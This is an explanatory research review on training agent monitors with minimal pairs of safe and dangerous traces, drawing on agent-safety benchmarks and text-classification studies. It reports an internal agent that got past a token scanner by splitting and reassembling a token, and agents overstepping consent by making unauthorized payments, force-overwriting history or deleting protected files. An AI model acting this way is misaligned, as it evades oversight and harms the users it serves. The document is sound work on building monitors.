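# Do minimal pairs of safe and dangerous traces teach agent monitors what makes an action dangerous?

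## Background: agent monitors, surface cues and minimal pairs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read files, run commands, send messages or make payments, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent monitor, also called a guard, guardrail or guard model, is a model that reads the record of those steps and judges whether the agent has done, or is about to do, something dangerous. Developers often train monitors on recorded runs labeled safe or dangerous. A monitor trained this way can give the right labels by relying on features that have nothing to do with danger, which is an old problem in machine learning.

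Minimal pairs are one proposed remedy. Developers take a trace, change the one fact that decides whether the action is safe, and train the monitor on both versions. Since the two are otherwise identical, only that fact should explain why one is safe and the other is not.

### What a monitor reads

An agent trace, or trajectory, is the record of an agent's run. Each trace in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of completed traces, contains user requests, the assistant's responses, its tool calls and the environment's feedback. Many traces also list and describe the tools available to the agent. *AgentDoG* (2026), a family of monitors from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, formally defines a trace as a sequence of steps, each consisting of an action and an observation. The trace is unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe. A thirty-step trace with one unsafe step is therefore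 labeled unsafe, even if the agent's final answer reads as harmless.

Some monitors check actions before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier that does this for tool calls and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic made this the default on several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Other monitors read the whole trace, during the run or after it ends. OpenAI built one after a scanner for access tokens blocked an internal agent, which then split a token into two fragments and reassembled it at runtime. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. By October 2026, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring over its internal agents, including a model-based reviewer, according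 to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

Some danger is clear from a single message, such as a request for help with a crime. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, call this harmful content and distinguish it from unsafe tool use, where the danger lies in how an action relates to the rest of the trace. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice and authorizes only a review, but the agent issues a payment. The vendor and amount are correct, so nothing in the payment call looks wrong by itself.

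Jiao and Anderson tested three openly available monitors on pairs of traces with identical messages and an identical final action, where only the description of the called tool differed. The monitors gave the unsafe trace the higher danger score no more often than expected by chance. On pairs that differed in harmful content, they gave the unsafe trace the higher score more than 70% of the time.

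### An upload and three shortcuts

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 matched pairs of traces. In one example, a user asks an agent to send the March sales file to a partner company. The agent finds the file, opens the company's policy record on data transfers, and proposes to upload the file to the partner's server. The upload is routine if the record permits the transfer, but a data leak if the record forbids it. A competent monitor therefore has to read the record and check that it applies to this file and this partner.

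Suppose a developer collects safe traces from ordinary office work and dangerous ones from a team that stages attacks. The staging software wraps certain documents in a tag. Nearly all staged runs end in a call to the upload tool, while most ordinary runs end in a search or a saved draft. Staged runs are also short, because the team starts the attack right away. A monitor could then label almost the whole training set correctly by looking for the tag, reading the name of the last tool, or counting steps, without ever opening the policy record.

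Such a monitor would score well on any test set from the same two sources. In use, it would block permitted uploads (over-blocking) and let through a forbidden transfer sent by e-mail at the end of a long run. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that each of these three kinds of cue predicted labels in public agent-safety data: a provenance tag, the exact tool name and the length of commands.

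### Guessing the label from half the question

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

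Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees it should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. Their classifier was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against a baseline of about 35%.

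The explanation was that workers relied on habits when they wrote sentences to order. For a contradiction, they often used a negation. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." For a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a purpose, such as providing for her family. For an entailed one, they dropped detail, which made the sentence shorter. 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven tokens (roughly, words) or fewer, while the median neutral one had nine. Some habits probably came from the instructions, whose sample entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment in the finished data.

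A cue in the data does no harm unless models use it. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. They then ran three strong inference systems on each part. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap is good evidence that models rely on the cues, but not proof, because a hypothesis without telltale words may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

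Models newer than those of 2018 still pick up these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that reads only hypotheses. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on model-written data. They transferred better from one language model's data to another's than to SNLI, which suggests that the language models produce similar cues of their own.

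This matters for agent traces because language models write many of them. The pipeline behind *AgentDoG*, which produced more than 100,000 synthetic traces, sets whether each trace will be safe or unsafe at the planning stage, before the models write it. SNLI's crowd workers likewise knew the label first and wrote text to fit it.

Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the easy examples can backfire. If every contradiction that contains the word "no" is removed, "no" then appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new cue that an example is not a contradiction. They suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

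### Safety facts and surface cues

A simple test separates the policy record from the tag. If changing one thing in the trace, and nothing else, changes the correct verdict, that thing is a safety fact. A surface cue goes with the label in the data, but changing it doesn't change the correct verdict. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) has examples of both safety facts and surface cues. For an operation on a database, the safety facts include whether a backup exists and how old it is, while the display label of the team that owns the database is irrelevant. A safety fact can also be a number. In another case, lower taxes bring a total exactly within the budget, and an operation that was out of bounds becomes legitimate.

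The test applies to a particular trace, so a feature can be a surface cue in one trace but not in another. A tool's name is a surface cue when the question is whether a policy permits an upload, but it can be close to what makes an action dangerous when one tool reads a database and another erases it. A tag that marks text as coming from an untrusted source gives a monitor information it should have, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out, so the tag's correlation with danger is not clearly spurious. Blocking every action that follows such a tag would still be a shortcut.

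The confusion also occurs in deployed monitors, in a subtler form than a stray tag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history by force. The surface cue was the presence of an approval, and the safety fact was whether that approval covered this action.

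### The argument for pairs

A minimal pair consists of two examples that differ by a small edit and carry opposite correct labels. For the upload it might look like this:

| Part of the trace | Safe version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Send the March sales file to the partner | Send the March sales file to the partner |
| Available tools | Find file, read policy, upload file | Find file, read policy, upload file |
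| Policy record | Sales data to this partner: permitted | Sales data to this partner: prohibited |
| Proposed action | Upload the file to the partner's server | Upload the file to the partner's server |
| Correct verdict | Allow | Block |

The change in the policy record is a label-flipping edit. A label-preserving edit, such as renaming the upload tool, changes the form of a trace but not the correct verdict.

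Two established methods use such edits. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data to which people or programs have added edited copies of the examples with flipped labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced it in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. In their inference data, the same hypothesis can appear with two different premises and a different label for each, so the hypothesis alone is little help in predicting the label. Gardner and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to testing with contrast sets. A contrast set adds slightly edited copies of a test example, most of which have a different correct answer, to check whether a model's answers change accordingly.

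The argument for training on minimal pairs is that context alone can't predict their labels. Context here means everything in a trace except the safety fact, including the tag, the tool name and the number of steps. The two traces in a pair have the same context but opposite labels. Any rule that uses only the context, however it combines these features, must give both traces the same label. It therefore gets one right and the other wrong, so its accuracy over any number of pairs is exactly 50%.

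Minimal pairs are appealing mainly because the builder does not need to identify the surface cues in advance. To balance negations across labels, someone must first notice that negation is a cue. Pairing balances every feature that the two members share, including those that nobody has noticed.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to the features that the two traces in a pair actually share. Concluding that minimal pairs produce a better monitor requires several more assumptions.

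The edit has to change only the safety fact, and both labels have to be correct, which is hard to achieve. Chen and colleagues checked all 300 of their pairs by program, then gave 120 of them to two human annotators. Both annotators agreed that only the intended fact had changed in 115 pairs, and that the unsafe version involved the intended violation in 107. Both passed 105 pairs (87.5%) on every criterion. This figure is conservative because nobody resolved the disagreements afterwards, but the pairs were carefully built and used short, explicit facts.

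The wording of the edit must not become a cue in its own right. In the table above, a monitor that blocks whenever it finds the word "prohibited" gets both versions right, but it would also block an upload to this partner when the record prohibits transfers only to another company. The shared context therefore matters too, since the prohibition is relevant only because it names the partner receiving the file. A pair narrows the explanation to the difference between its two versions, but that difference can always be described in more than one way. For example, the dangerous version here is also one character longer. Only variety across pairs, both in the facts and in how the records express them, can rule out the wrong descriptions.

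Editing must also leave no marks that correlate with the label. If a dataset builder always makes dangerous traces by rewriting real safe ones, any sign of rewriting, such as a slightly stilted sentence, predicts danger. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested for such signs by training models to tell original text from revised text.

Training on minimal pairs also assumes that the monitor receives the safety fact. The Claude Code classifier, as Anthropic first described it, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, because they can contain hostile text. If a tool returned the policy record, the two versions of the upload would reach that classifier as identical inputs with opposite labels, so training could not teach it to tell them apart. Anthropic later gave the classifier some facts of this kind, including whether the destination of a code upload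 is public or private, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

Finally, the 50% figure applies only to the pairs. If a cue predicts 90% of the labels in ordinary traces, and pairs make up half of the training data, the cue is right 70% of the time over the whole set. Learning it would therefore still help a monitor predict the labels.

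## Deciding which fact should differ between the safe and the dangerous trace

A minimal pair teaches a monitor about the fact that differs between its two versions, so a developer has to choose that fact before writing any edits. The monitor can ignore any fact that never varies in the training data without losing accuracy on that data. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about testing, using the example of a request to share a camera stream. If the resident has consented in every test case, a system that checks for consent and one that never does can behave identically, and no statistic from the test can distinguish them. The difference shows only when a test case withdraws consent and leaves the rest of the request unchanged.

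### Four kinds of safety fact

Chen and colleagues sorted the facts in their benchmark into four kinds. Authorization is whether a record grants the action. A constraint is an explicit rule that permits or forbids it. Effect is what the action would do, or a property of the thing it acts on. Scope or consent is whether the agreed purpose, audience or use extends to this action. The pair in the previous section changed a constraint, but the same upload to the partner company can become dangerous in all four ways:

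| Kind of fact | Safe version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The delivery ledger has an entry for this file and this partner | The delivery ledger has no such entry |
| Constraint | The transfer rule includes this partner | The transfer rule excludes this partner |
| Effect | The file contains regional sales totals | The file contains individual customers' names and purchases |
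| Scope or consent | The agreed use of the data covers delivery to this partner | The agreed use of the data is internal analysis only |

The user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed upload are the same in every row. The other three facts must also be favorable in both versions of each pair. If the ledger has no entry for the partner, a more generous transfer rule doesn't make the upload safe, so the edit doesn't change the label.

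The benchmark has 75 pairs of each kind, spread evenly over code repositories, data handling and access control. The actions include publishing a package, creating a share link and granting someone an administrator role. Programs checked that each pair differed in one fact of the intended kind, and that the proposed tool call was valid and referred to things that exist in the case. The 300 pairs come from 43 families of templates, so they are less varied than 300 independently written pairs would be. The main results still held when Chen and colleagues left out each family in turn.

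In the human audit of 120 pairs, both annotators accepted the safe version as safe in 118 pairs, but accepted the dangerous version as a violation in only 107. Most disagreements were between "pass" and "unclear". For example, a missing ledger entry might mean that nobody approved the delivery, or that nobody has recorded it yet. A developer who wants a clear label has to rule out the innocent explanation.

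Three of the four kinds concern permission, and only effect concerns the harm itself. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) divides the harm more finely, into six dimensions: the intensity of the harm, the number of people or things affected, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action first, and whether anyone can undo it. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in one version and an intensive-care monitor in the other.

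Most of these dimensions vary by degree, which makes pairs harder to write. Sending a message to forty people instead of four raises the stakes but may not change the correct verdict. Shang and colleagues did build pairs in which the agent can fulfill the request safely in one version but not in the other. Their benchmark of 1,249 items has only 408 matched pairs because some items had no valid minimal counterpart.

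The two lists can also lead to different labels for the same action. In one of Shang and colleagues' cases, a user approves the sharing of customers' personal data in advance and then becomes unavailable. Shang and colleagues treat this as a loss of oversight, which makes going ahead more dangerous. A developer using the authorization heading could instead treat the user's approval as the fact that makes the sharing safe. Training on pairs can't settle which label is right, because the monitor learns whichever one the developer chose.

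### Which facts models already follow

Chen and colleagues gave both versions of every pair to six open-weight models and asked for a one-line verdict, allow or block. Each model judged each version eight times, under four wordings of the instruction. The table shows how far the share of "block" verdicts rose, in percentage points, from the safe version to the dangerous one. A model that always followed the fact would score 100. (Later sections use this kind of sensitivity as a test score for trained monitors.)

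| Model | Authorization | Constraint | Effect | Scope or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 42.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.2 | 93.7 | 72.7 | 46.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 60.2 | 87.2 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 41.2 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5 | 88.3 | 53.5 | 32.0 |

Changing a constraint moved the verdicts by 83.7 to 94.5 points, while changing scope or consent moved them by only 31.0 to 46.8. Almost all the errors were dangerous actions that the models allowed, since no model blocked more than 2% of the safe versions. Mistral Small blocked no safe versions, so its 31.0 points on scope or consent mean that it allowed 69% of the dangerous actions in those pairs.

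These models already follow explicit rules well without training on the pairs, so more constraint pairs would teach them little. Pairs about scope, consent and authorization would teach them the most. This fits Anthropic's experience with the Claude Code classifier, which often misjudged the user's consent. Authorization also matters because agents often get it wrong. In a test with customer-service agents, *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail that checks tool calls against formal rules, stopped 572 calls for lack of authorization, more than for any other reason. Many of these calls would have changed a customer's records without the customer's confirmation.

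The gap between the kinds of fact may come partly from how the pairs express them. A rule that excludes the recipient makes the answer nearly explicit, while a note that limits data to internal analysis requires the model to infer that sending it to a partner falls outside that use. The instructions may also contribute, because separate wordings drew attention to constraints, effects and authorization, but none was devoted to scope or consent. If human annotators found some of the dangerous versions unclear, a model was not always wrong to allow them.

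The choice also depends on the model that will become the monitor. The six models ranged from 49.2 to 94.7 points on effect, so effect pairs would be nearly useless for one model and valuable for another. A developer can find out which pairs would help by running the untrained model on a few dozen of each kind.

The same facts had less influence when the models acted as the agent and chose the next step. Across all 300 pairs, changing the fact shifted how often they took the proposed action by 1.7 to 42.0 points, compared with 52.8 to 73.2 points for their verdicts.

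Stronger models may respond more to a change in one fact. *DailySafe* (2026) tested four models, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 60 pairs of conversations that differed in only one earlier user message. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters, and the user says earlier that the vehicle is 2.26 meters high in one version and 2.00 meters in the other. Removing the danger raised the rate at which the models went along with the plan by 64.4 to 72.2 points. The pairs are everyday conversations, not agent traces, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the deciding fact can appear well before the final request.

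### Duties left undone

All the pairs so far test whether a proposed action is acceptable, but an agent can also cause danger by stopping too soon. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, use "obligation" for a required safety step that the agent did not take. In one of their traces, a coding agent adds a "remember me" option to a backup program's login. The functional tests pass and the agent finishes, but it never adds the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie keeps working.

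Such omissions are common. Feng and colleagues examined coding benchmark runs in which the agent's code worked. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.9% of runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. A language model assigned these labels, and the two categories are hard to separate. For example, writing a login without an expiry check could count as either an unfulfilled obligation or the forbidden act of writing insecure code.

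Existing monitors rarely notice the omissions. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 real traces, half with unfulfilled obligations, and asked models to list them. Three guard models found at most 5.6% of the obligations. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0%.

The one fact that differs can be whether the agent fulfils an obligation. Suppose the agent has to decrypt the sales file into a temporary folder before uploading it. It deletes the decrypted copy afterwards in the safe trace but not in the dangerous one. This makes the safe trace one step longer and adds a delete command, and a monitor could learn to treat either difference as a sign of safety. The developer can reduce this problem by having the agent delete an unrelated file in the dangerous trace. Alternatively, the developer can keep every action the same, so that the agent leaves the copy in both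 traces, and change the fact that creates the obligation. The copy is a leak if other users' programs can read the folder, but the agent doesn't need to delete it if the system erases the folder as soon as the run ends.

Minimal pairs are less suitable when a dangerous trace has several unfulfilled obligations. Only 24 of the 120 dangerous traces in the benchmark had exactly one, and the average was 2.83. Adding one missing step to any of the other 96 leaves it dangerous, so the safe-or-dangerous label stays the same. The edit does change the correct list of obligations, so pairs could still work for a monitor that has to produce that list.

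Feng and colleagues got a safe counterpart for each dangerous trace by rerunning the same task until an agent left nothing undone, so the two traces share a request but may differ at every step rather than in one fact. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter monitor on 40,000 synthetic traces, choosing in advance which obligations each trace would leave unfulfilled. The share of obligations it found rose from 15.3% to 57.5%. This shows that a monitor can learn to spot omissions, but not whether minimal pairs would teach it better.

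Their results do suggest that a developer could also vary how early in the trace the obligation arises. Across five models, the share of obligations found was 42.8% when the earliest one arose within the last four actions of the trace, and 25.5% when more than sixteen actions followed it. Pairs in which the obligation always arises near the end would leave out the cases that models find hardest.

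### Danger spread over several steps

A monitor that reads finished traces needs only one label per trace, but one that checks each action before it runs needs a label for every step. When danger builds up gradually, it is not obvious which step to label dangerous. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three points: the first action that reveals preparation for harm, the first that is itself unsafe, and the first that does the harm. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would trigger a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) labels only the steps that directly carry out an attack, but warns that the preparatory steps are not free of risk. The same step can therefore be labeled safe in one dataset and dangerous in another. Even a clear threat in the trace doesn't settle the label, because the agent may handle it safely, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point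 out in *StepGuard*.

A pair of traces that differ in one fact works when that fact comes before a step and determines whether the step is dangerous. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns that certain files carry a critical-asset tag, and later bypasses a confirmation prompt and deletes them all. A developer could make the safe trace by changing what the agent learns, so that the files are temporary ones the user wants gone, and leaving the deletion as it was.

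This pair teaches the monitor that the deletion is dangerous, but not when to step in. Models often get this timing wrong. Sun and colleagues had sixteen models read 1,139 traces turn by turn and decide when to stop the agent. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped it within the right window and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of cases. On average, the models stopped the agent before any sign of danger in 46.6% of traces, and too late in only 0.4%. Most of these models are now old, but the imbalance between early and late stops is large. One way to teach timing with pairs is to cut both traces at successive steps. Until the deciding fact appears, the traces are identical and the correct verdict for both is to continue, so a monitor that stops early gets both wrong.

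The method fails when no single step matters much. Suppose the agent sends the partner twelve small extracts that together make up the full customer list. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) argues that steps that are each authorized can add up to a violation. Without one of the extracts, the agent still leaks most of the list, so no small edit to the actions makes the trace clearly safe. A developer could instead change whether the partner may hold the full list. That is a valid one-fact pair, but the monitor can classify both traces correctly by reading the permission, without learning to add up the extracts.

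### Facts that matter only in combination

*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that enforces security rules on agents' tools. In one example, one tool reads records from a database and another posts updates to a project on GitHub, an outside service. Each is acceptable alone, but an agent that reads sensitive records and then posts an update could send that data outside the company, so the system blocks that sequence.

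To make a one-fact pair, the developer can remove the database read from the dangerous trace and keep the update. The labels are correct because only the trace with the read is dangerous. But if every pair looks like this, a monitor can get them all right by blocking whenever the agent reads the database, and it will then block harmless reads. The developer needs a second pair in which the safe trace keeps the read and lacks the update. Together, the pairs show that neither step is dangerous alone. Order also matters here, so the developer should add a safe trace in which the update comes before the read.

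Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so two facts have four and five have 32. Developers rarely need all of them, only the ones that separate the correct rule from simpler rules that would otherwise also fit the pairs. Shang and colleagues changed their six dimensions one at a time and left combinations to future work.

The opposite problem arises when either of two facts is enough to make an action safe. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the request, the policy and the action's effect fixed across four versions and changes only the evidence of authorization. Two of the versions are lawful, often for different reasons. For example, the agent may hold an active grant in one and have taken over the task through an accepted handoff in the other. A monitor trained only on pairs about grants could learn that a missing grant means danger, and would then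 block every valid handoff. If a trace contains both a grant and a handoff, removing only one doesn't change the label. Each route to permission therefore needs its own pair, with the other route absent from both traces.

### Labels that depend on the policy in force

An action can be acceptable at one company and forbidden at another. One-fact pairs handle this well if the monitor also reads the policy. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to read a policy together with a trace and name the rules the agent broke. Some of their edits change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but not the trace. Others keep the policy and change what happened, for example whether the agent refused or went ahead.

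Their largest monitor, with 8 billion parameters, was right on 89.5% of 1,000 test cases, half of which contained violations. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a monitor with fixed risk categories, scored 58.9% when given the same policies. These test cases were made by the same process as the new monitor's training data. On DynaBench, an independent test with other rules, the new monitor scored 76.8%, below the 80.1% of an earlier monitor that also reads policies. No experiment removed the edited examples from training, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

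In practice, a monitor may first have to work out which policy applies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RePolicy* that an action allowed in a personal workspace may need explicit approval in a shared one. A pair can capture this by changing the workspace and supplying both policies in each version, so that the monitor has to use the workspace to find the right policy before it can judge the action. In *RePolicy*'s tests, the trained monitor retrieved the right policy about 97% of the time even with 50 to choose from, so this step was seldom the obstacle.

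Policies also differ in what counts as a violation. An agent that tries and fails to upload a forbidden file has broken a rule against attempting the transfer, but not a rule against completing it. *StepSafe* counts an attempt at an irreversible operation as unsafe even when it fails. A developer who combines pairs from several sources should therefore state the rule in each trace, or the training data will give the same failed upload opposite labels with no fact to explain the difference.

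## What training on edited pairs gained in text classification

Good pairs take work to choose and write, so a developer needs to know how much they improve a classifier. Most of the evidence comes from text classification, where researchers have trained models on edited pairs since 2019, usually with film reviews or natural language inference.

### How workers edited the examples

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform to edit 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half of them positive and half negative. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the review coherent and change nothing else. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a sports movie's scenes and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed a description of an underwater world from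 "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. This left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

The study also used 2,500 examples from the inference dataset SNLI. Workers revised each example to fit each of the other two labels, once by changing only the hypothesis and once by changing only the premise. Three other workers then checked each label. The training set had about 1,670 original examples and 6,664 edited ones. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole study cost $10,778.

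### Accuracy on edited test examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the edited reviews, or both. The table shows the accuracy (%) of two of them. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
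|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers left such words in place when they edited a review to reverse its sentiment, so a negative horror review became a positive one that still contained "horror". When trained only on edited reviews, the SVM failed on the originals. It did well on both tests only when it was trained on both versions.

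Training on pairs instead of the same number of original reviews raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points, compared with 33 for the SVM. BERT scored 82.2% on the edited test even without training on any edited reviews, perhaps because "horror" had no fixed sentiment in the much larger body of text it was pretrained on. Today's monitors start from far larger pretrained models, so they may gain even less from pairs that only break simple word associations.

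In the last row, the same 1,707 edits are mixed with 19,000 original reviews, so pairs are a small part of the training data. The SVM scored 76.2% on the edited test, down from 87.3%, and Naive Bayes, another simple word-based classifier, fell from 91.2% to 48.4%. The shortcut still worked on most of the training reviews. BERT lost only about a point.

On inference, the benefit depended on which sentence the workers had edited. BERT trained on 8,300 original examples scored 44.6% on edited premises and 66.1% on edited hypotheses. Trained on the same number of examples, most of them edited, it scored 64.6% and 69.6%, but its score on the original test fell by 4.3 points. With 500,000 original examples, it scored 74.3% on edited hypotheses, higher than with the pairs, but only 54.3% on edited premises. Even that much original data did not replace the premise edits, which prevent a model from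 succeeding by using the hypothesis alone.

Training a classifier on only the hypotheses confirmed that the edits had removed this cue. The classifier scored 60.2% on the original test after training on 8,300 original examples, 44.0% after training on the mixture, and 32.4% after training on the edits alone. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%.

### Why models rely on surface cues

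The review classifiers used genre words even though every review contained an opinion. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation based on a small linear model. In this model, a label *y* depends only on a feature *x₁*, such as the opinion in a review. A second feature *x₂*, such as the genre, has no effect on *y*, but a hidden common cause makes it correlate with *x₁*. If *x₁* is measured perfectly, the regression gives *x₂* a weight of zero, because *x₂* adds nothing to what *x₁* explains.

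The result changes when there is random error in the measurement of *x₁*. In the simplest case, the hidden cause affects both features with strength 1, and the hidden cause and each feature's own random part have variance 1. If the error has variance *s* and the true effect of *x₁* is *a*, the weights are:

- weight on *x₁* = 3*a* / (3 + 2*s*)
- weight on *x₂* = *sa* / (3 + 2*s*)

With no error, the weights are *a* and 0. At *s* = 3, both are *a*/3. As the error grows without limit, the weight on *x₁* falls to zero and the weight on *x₂* rises to *a*/2. The irrelevant feature becomes useful because it carries some of the information about *x₁* that the error has destroyed.

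A model trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has an effect similar to measurement error. By the same logic, a monitor that often misreads policy records may also learn to rely on a tag. Pairs prevent this because, if every genre appears equally often with both opinions, *x₂* no longer correlates with *x₁* or *y*, and its weight is zero however large the error is. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative, since real text doesn't divide neatly into two features.

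They tested one prediction of the model by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that workers had edited should lower accuracy most on reviews of a different kind, where genre is little help, and replacing other words should lower it less there. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on IMDb and on Yelp, a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

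| Words replaced in training | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edited words | about −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | about −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

On IMDb, the two kinds of damage reduced performance by about the same amount. On Yelp, losing the edited words reduced it far more, even though they make up the smaller part of a review. The prediction held less well for BERT, which also lost 13.6 points on Yelp when the other words were gone, so those words can't have been only distractions. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced the words that an automatic method had picked out as important to a classifier, the pattern did not appear, so the workers had evidently found something that these methods missed. The experiment supports the idea that edits mark what carries over to new data, but no model in it was trained on pairs.

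### Training on the direction of the edit

Developers usually add the edited copies to the training set and shuffle it, which discards the information about which two examples form a pair. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, found a use for it. Their classifier represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers. Subtracting one member's vector from the other's gives the direction in which the text must move for its label to change. The classifier has a direction of its own, the gradient *g*, in which its output changes fastest. They added a penalty for any mismatch between the two:

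penalty = 1 − cos(*g*, *x₂* − *x₁*)

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the vectors of the two members. The penalty is 0 when the directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

On sentiment, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.5 points beyond the gain from the edited reviews. On Yelp, for example, accuracy was 82.8% with original reviews alone, 87.4% with edited reviews added, and 88.8% with the penalty as well. When the researchers paired reviews at random, accuracy on film reviews fell to about chance, so correct pairing was essential.

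The inference results are weaker. Adding edits in the usual way lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, which was not used in training, from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the penalty raised it to 46.8%. With random pairs, the penalty raised it to 45.7%, so the correct pairing accounts for only 1.1 of the 4.4 points recovered. The models were simple and had little training data, and Teney and colleagues left larger language models to future work.

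### When an edit is worth more than a new example

Editing an existing example can be worthwhile even if it improves a model no more than a new example would, as long as the edit costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck*, using yes-or-no questions about a passage. Workers changed up to four words of a question, usually to flip its answer, and expanded a set of about 4,000 questions to 17,000. Other workers checked the answers.

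The researchers defined the cost ratio *r* as the cost of an edited question divided by the cost of a new one. If a group contains one new question and *c* − 1 edits of it, then *C* groups cost:

budget = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

With a ratio of 0.6, a budget for 1,500 new questions covers about 536 groups of four, or 2,143 questions. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did 9% better on questions edited by experts and 4.5% better on questions from another dataset, MultiRC, after training on these groups than after training on 1,500 separate questions. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so the 4.5% gain there is about a dozen more correct answers.

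When edited questions cost as much as new ones, training sets that included them performed about as well on most tests as sets of only new questions. The benefit came from having more questions for the same money. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60. Edited agent traces could also be cheap, because changing a policy record leaves the rest of the trace usable, while a new trace requires a new run. But someone still has to check that the edit changed which verdict is correct, and for a long trace that check may cost more than the edit.

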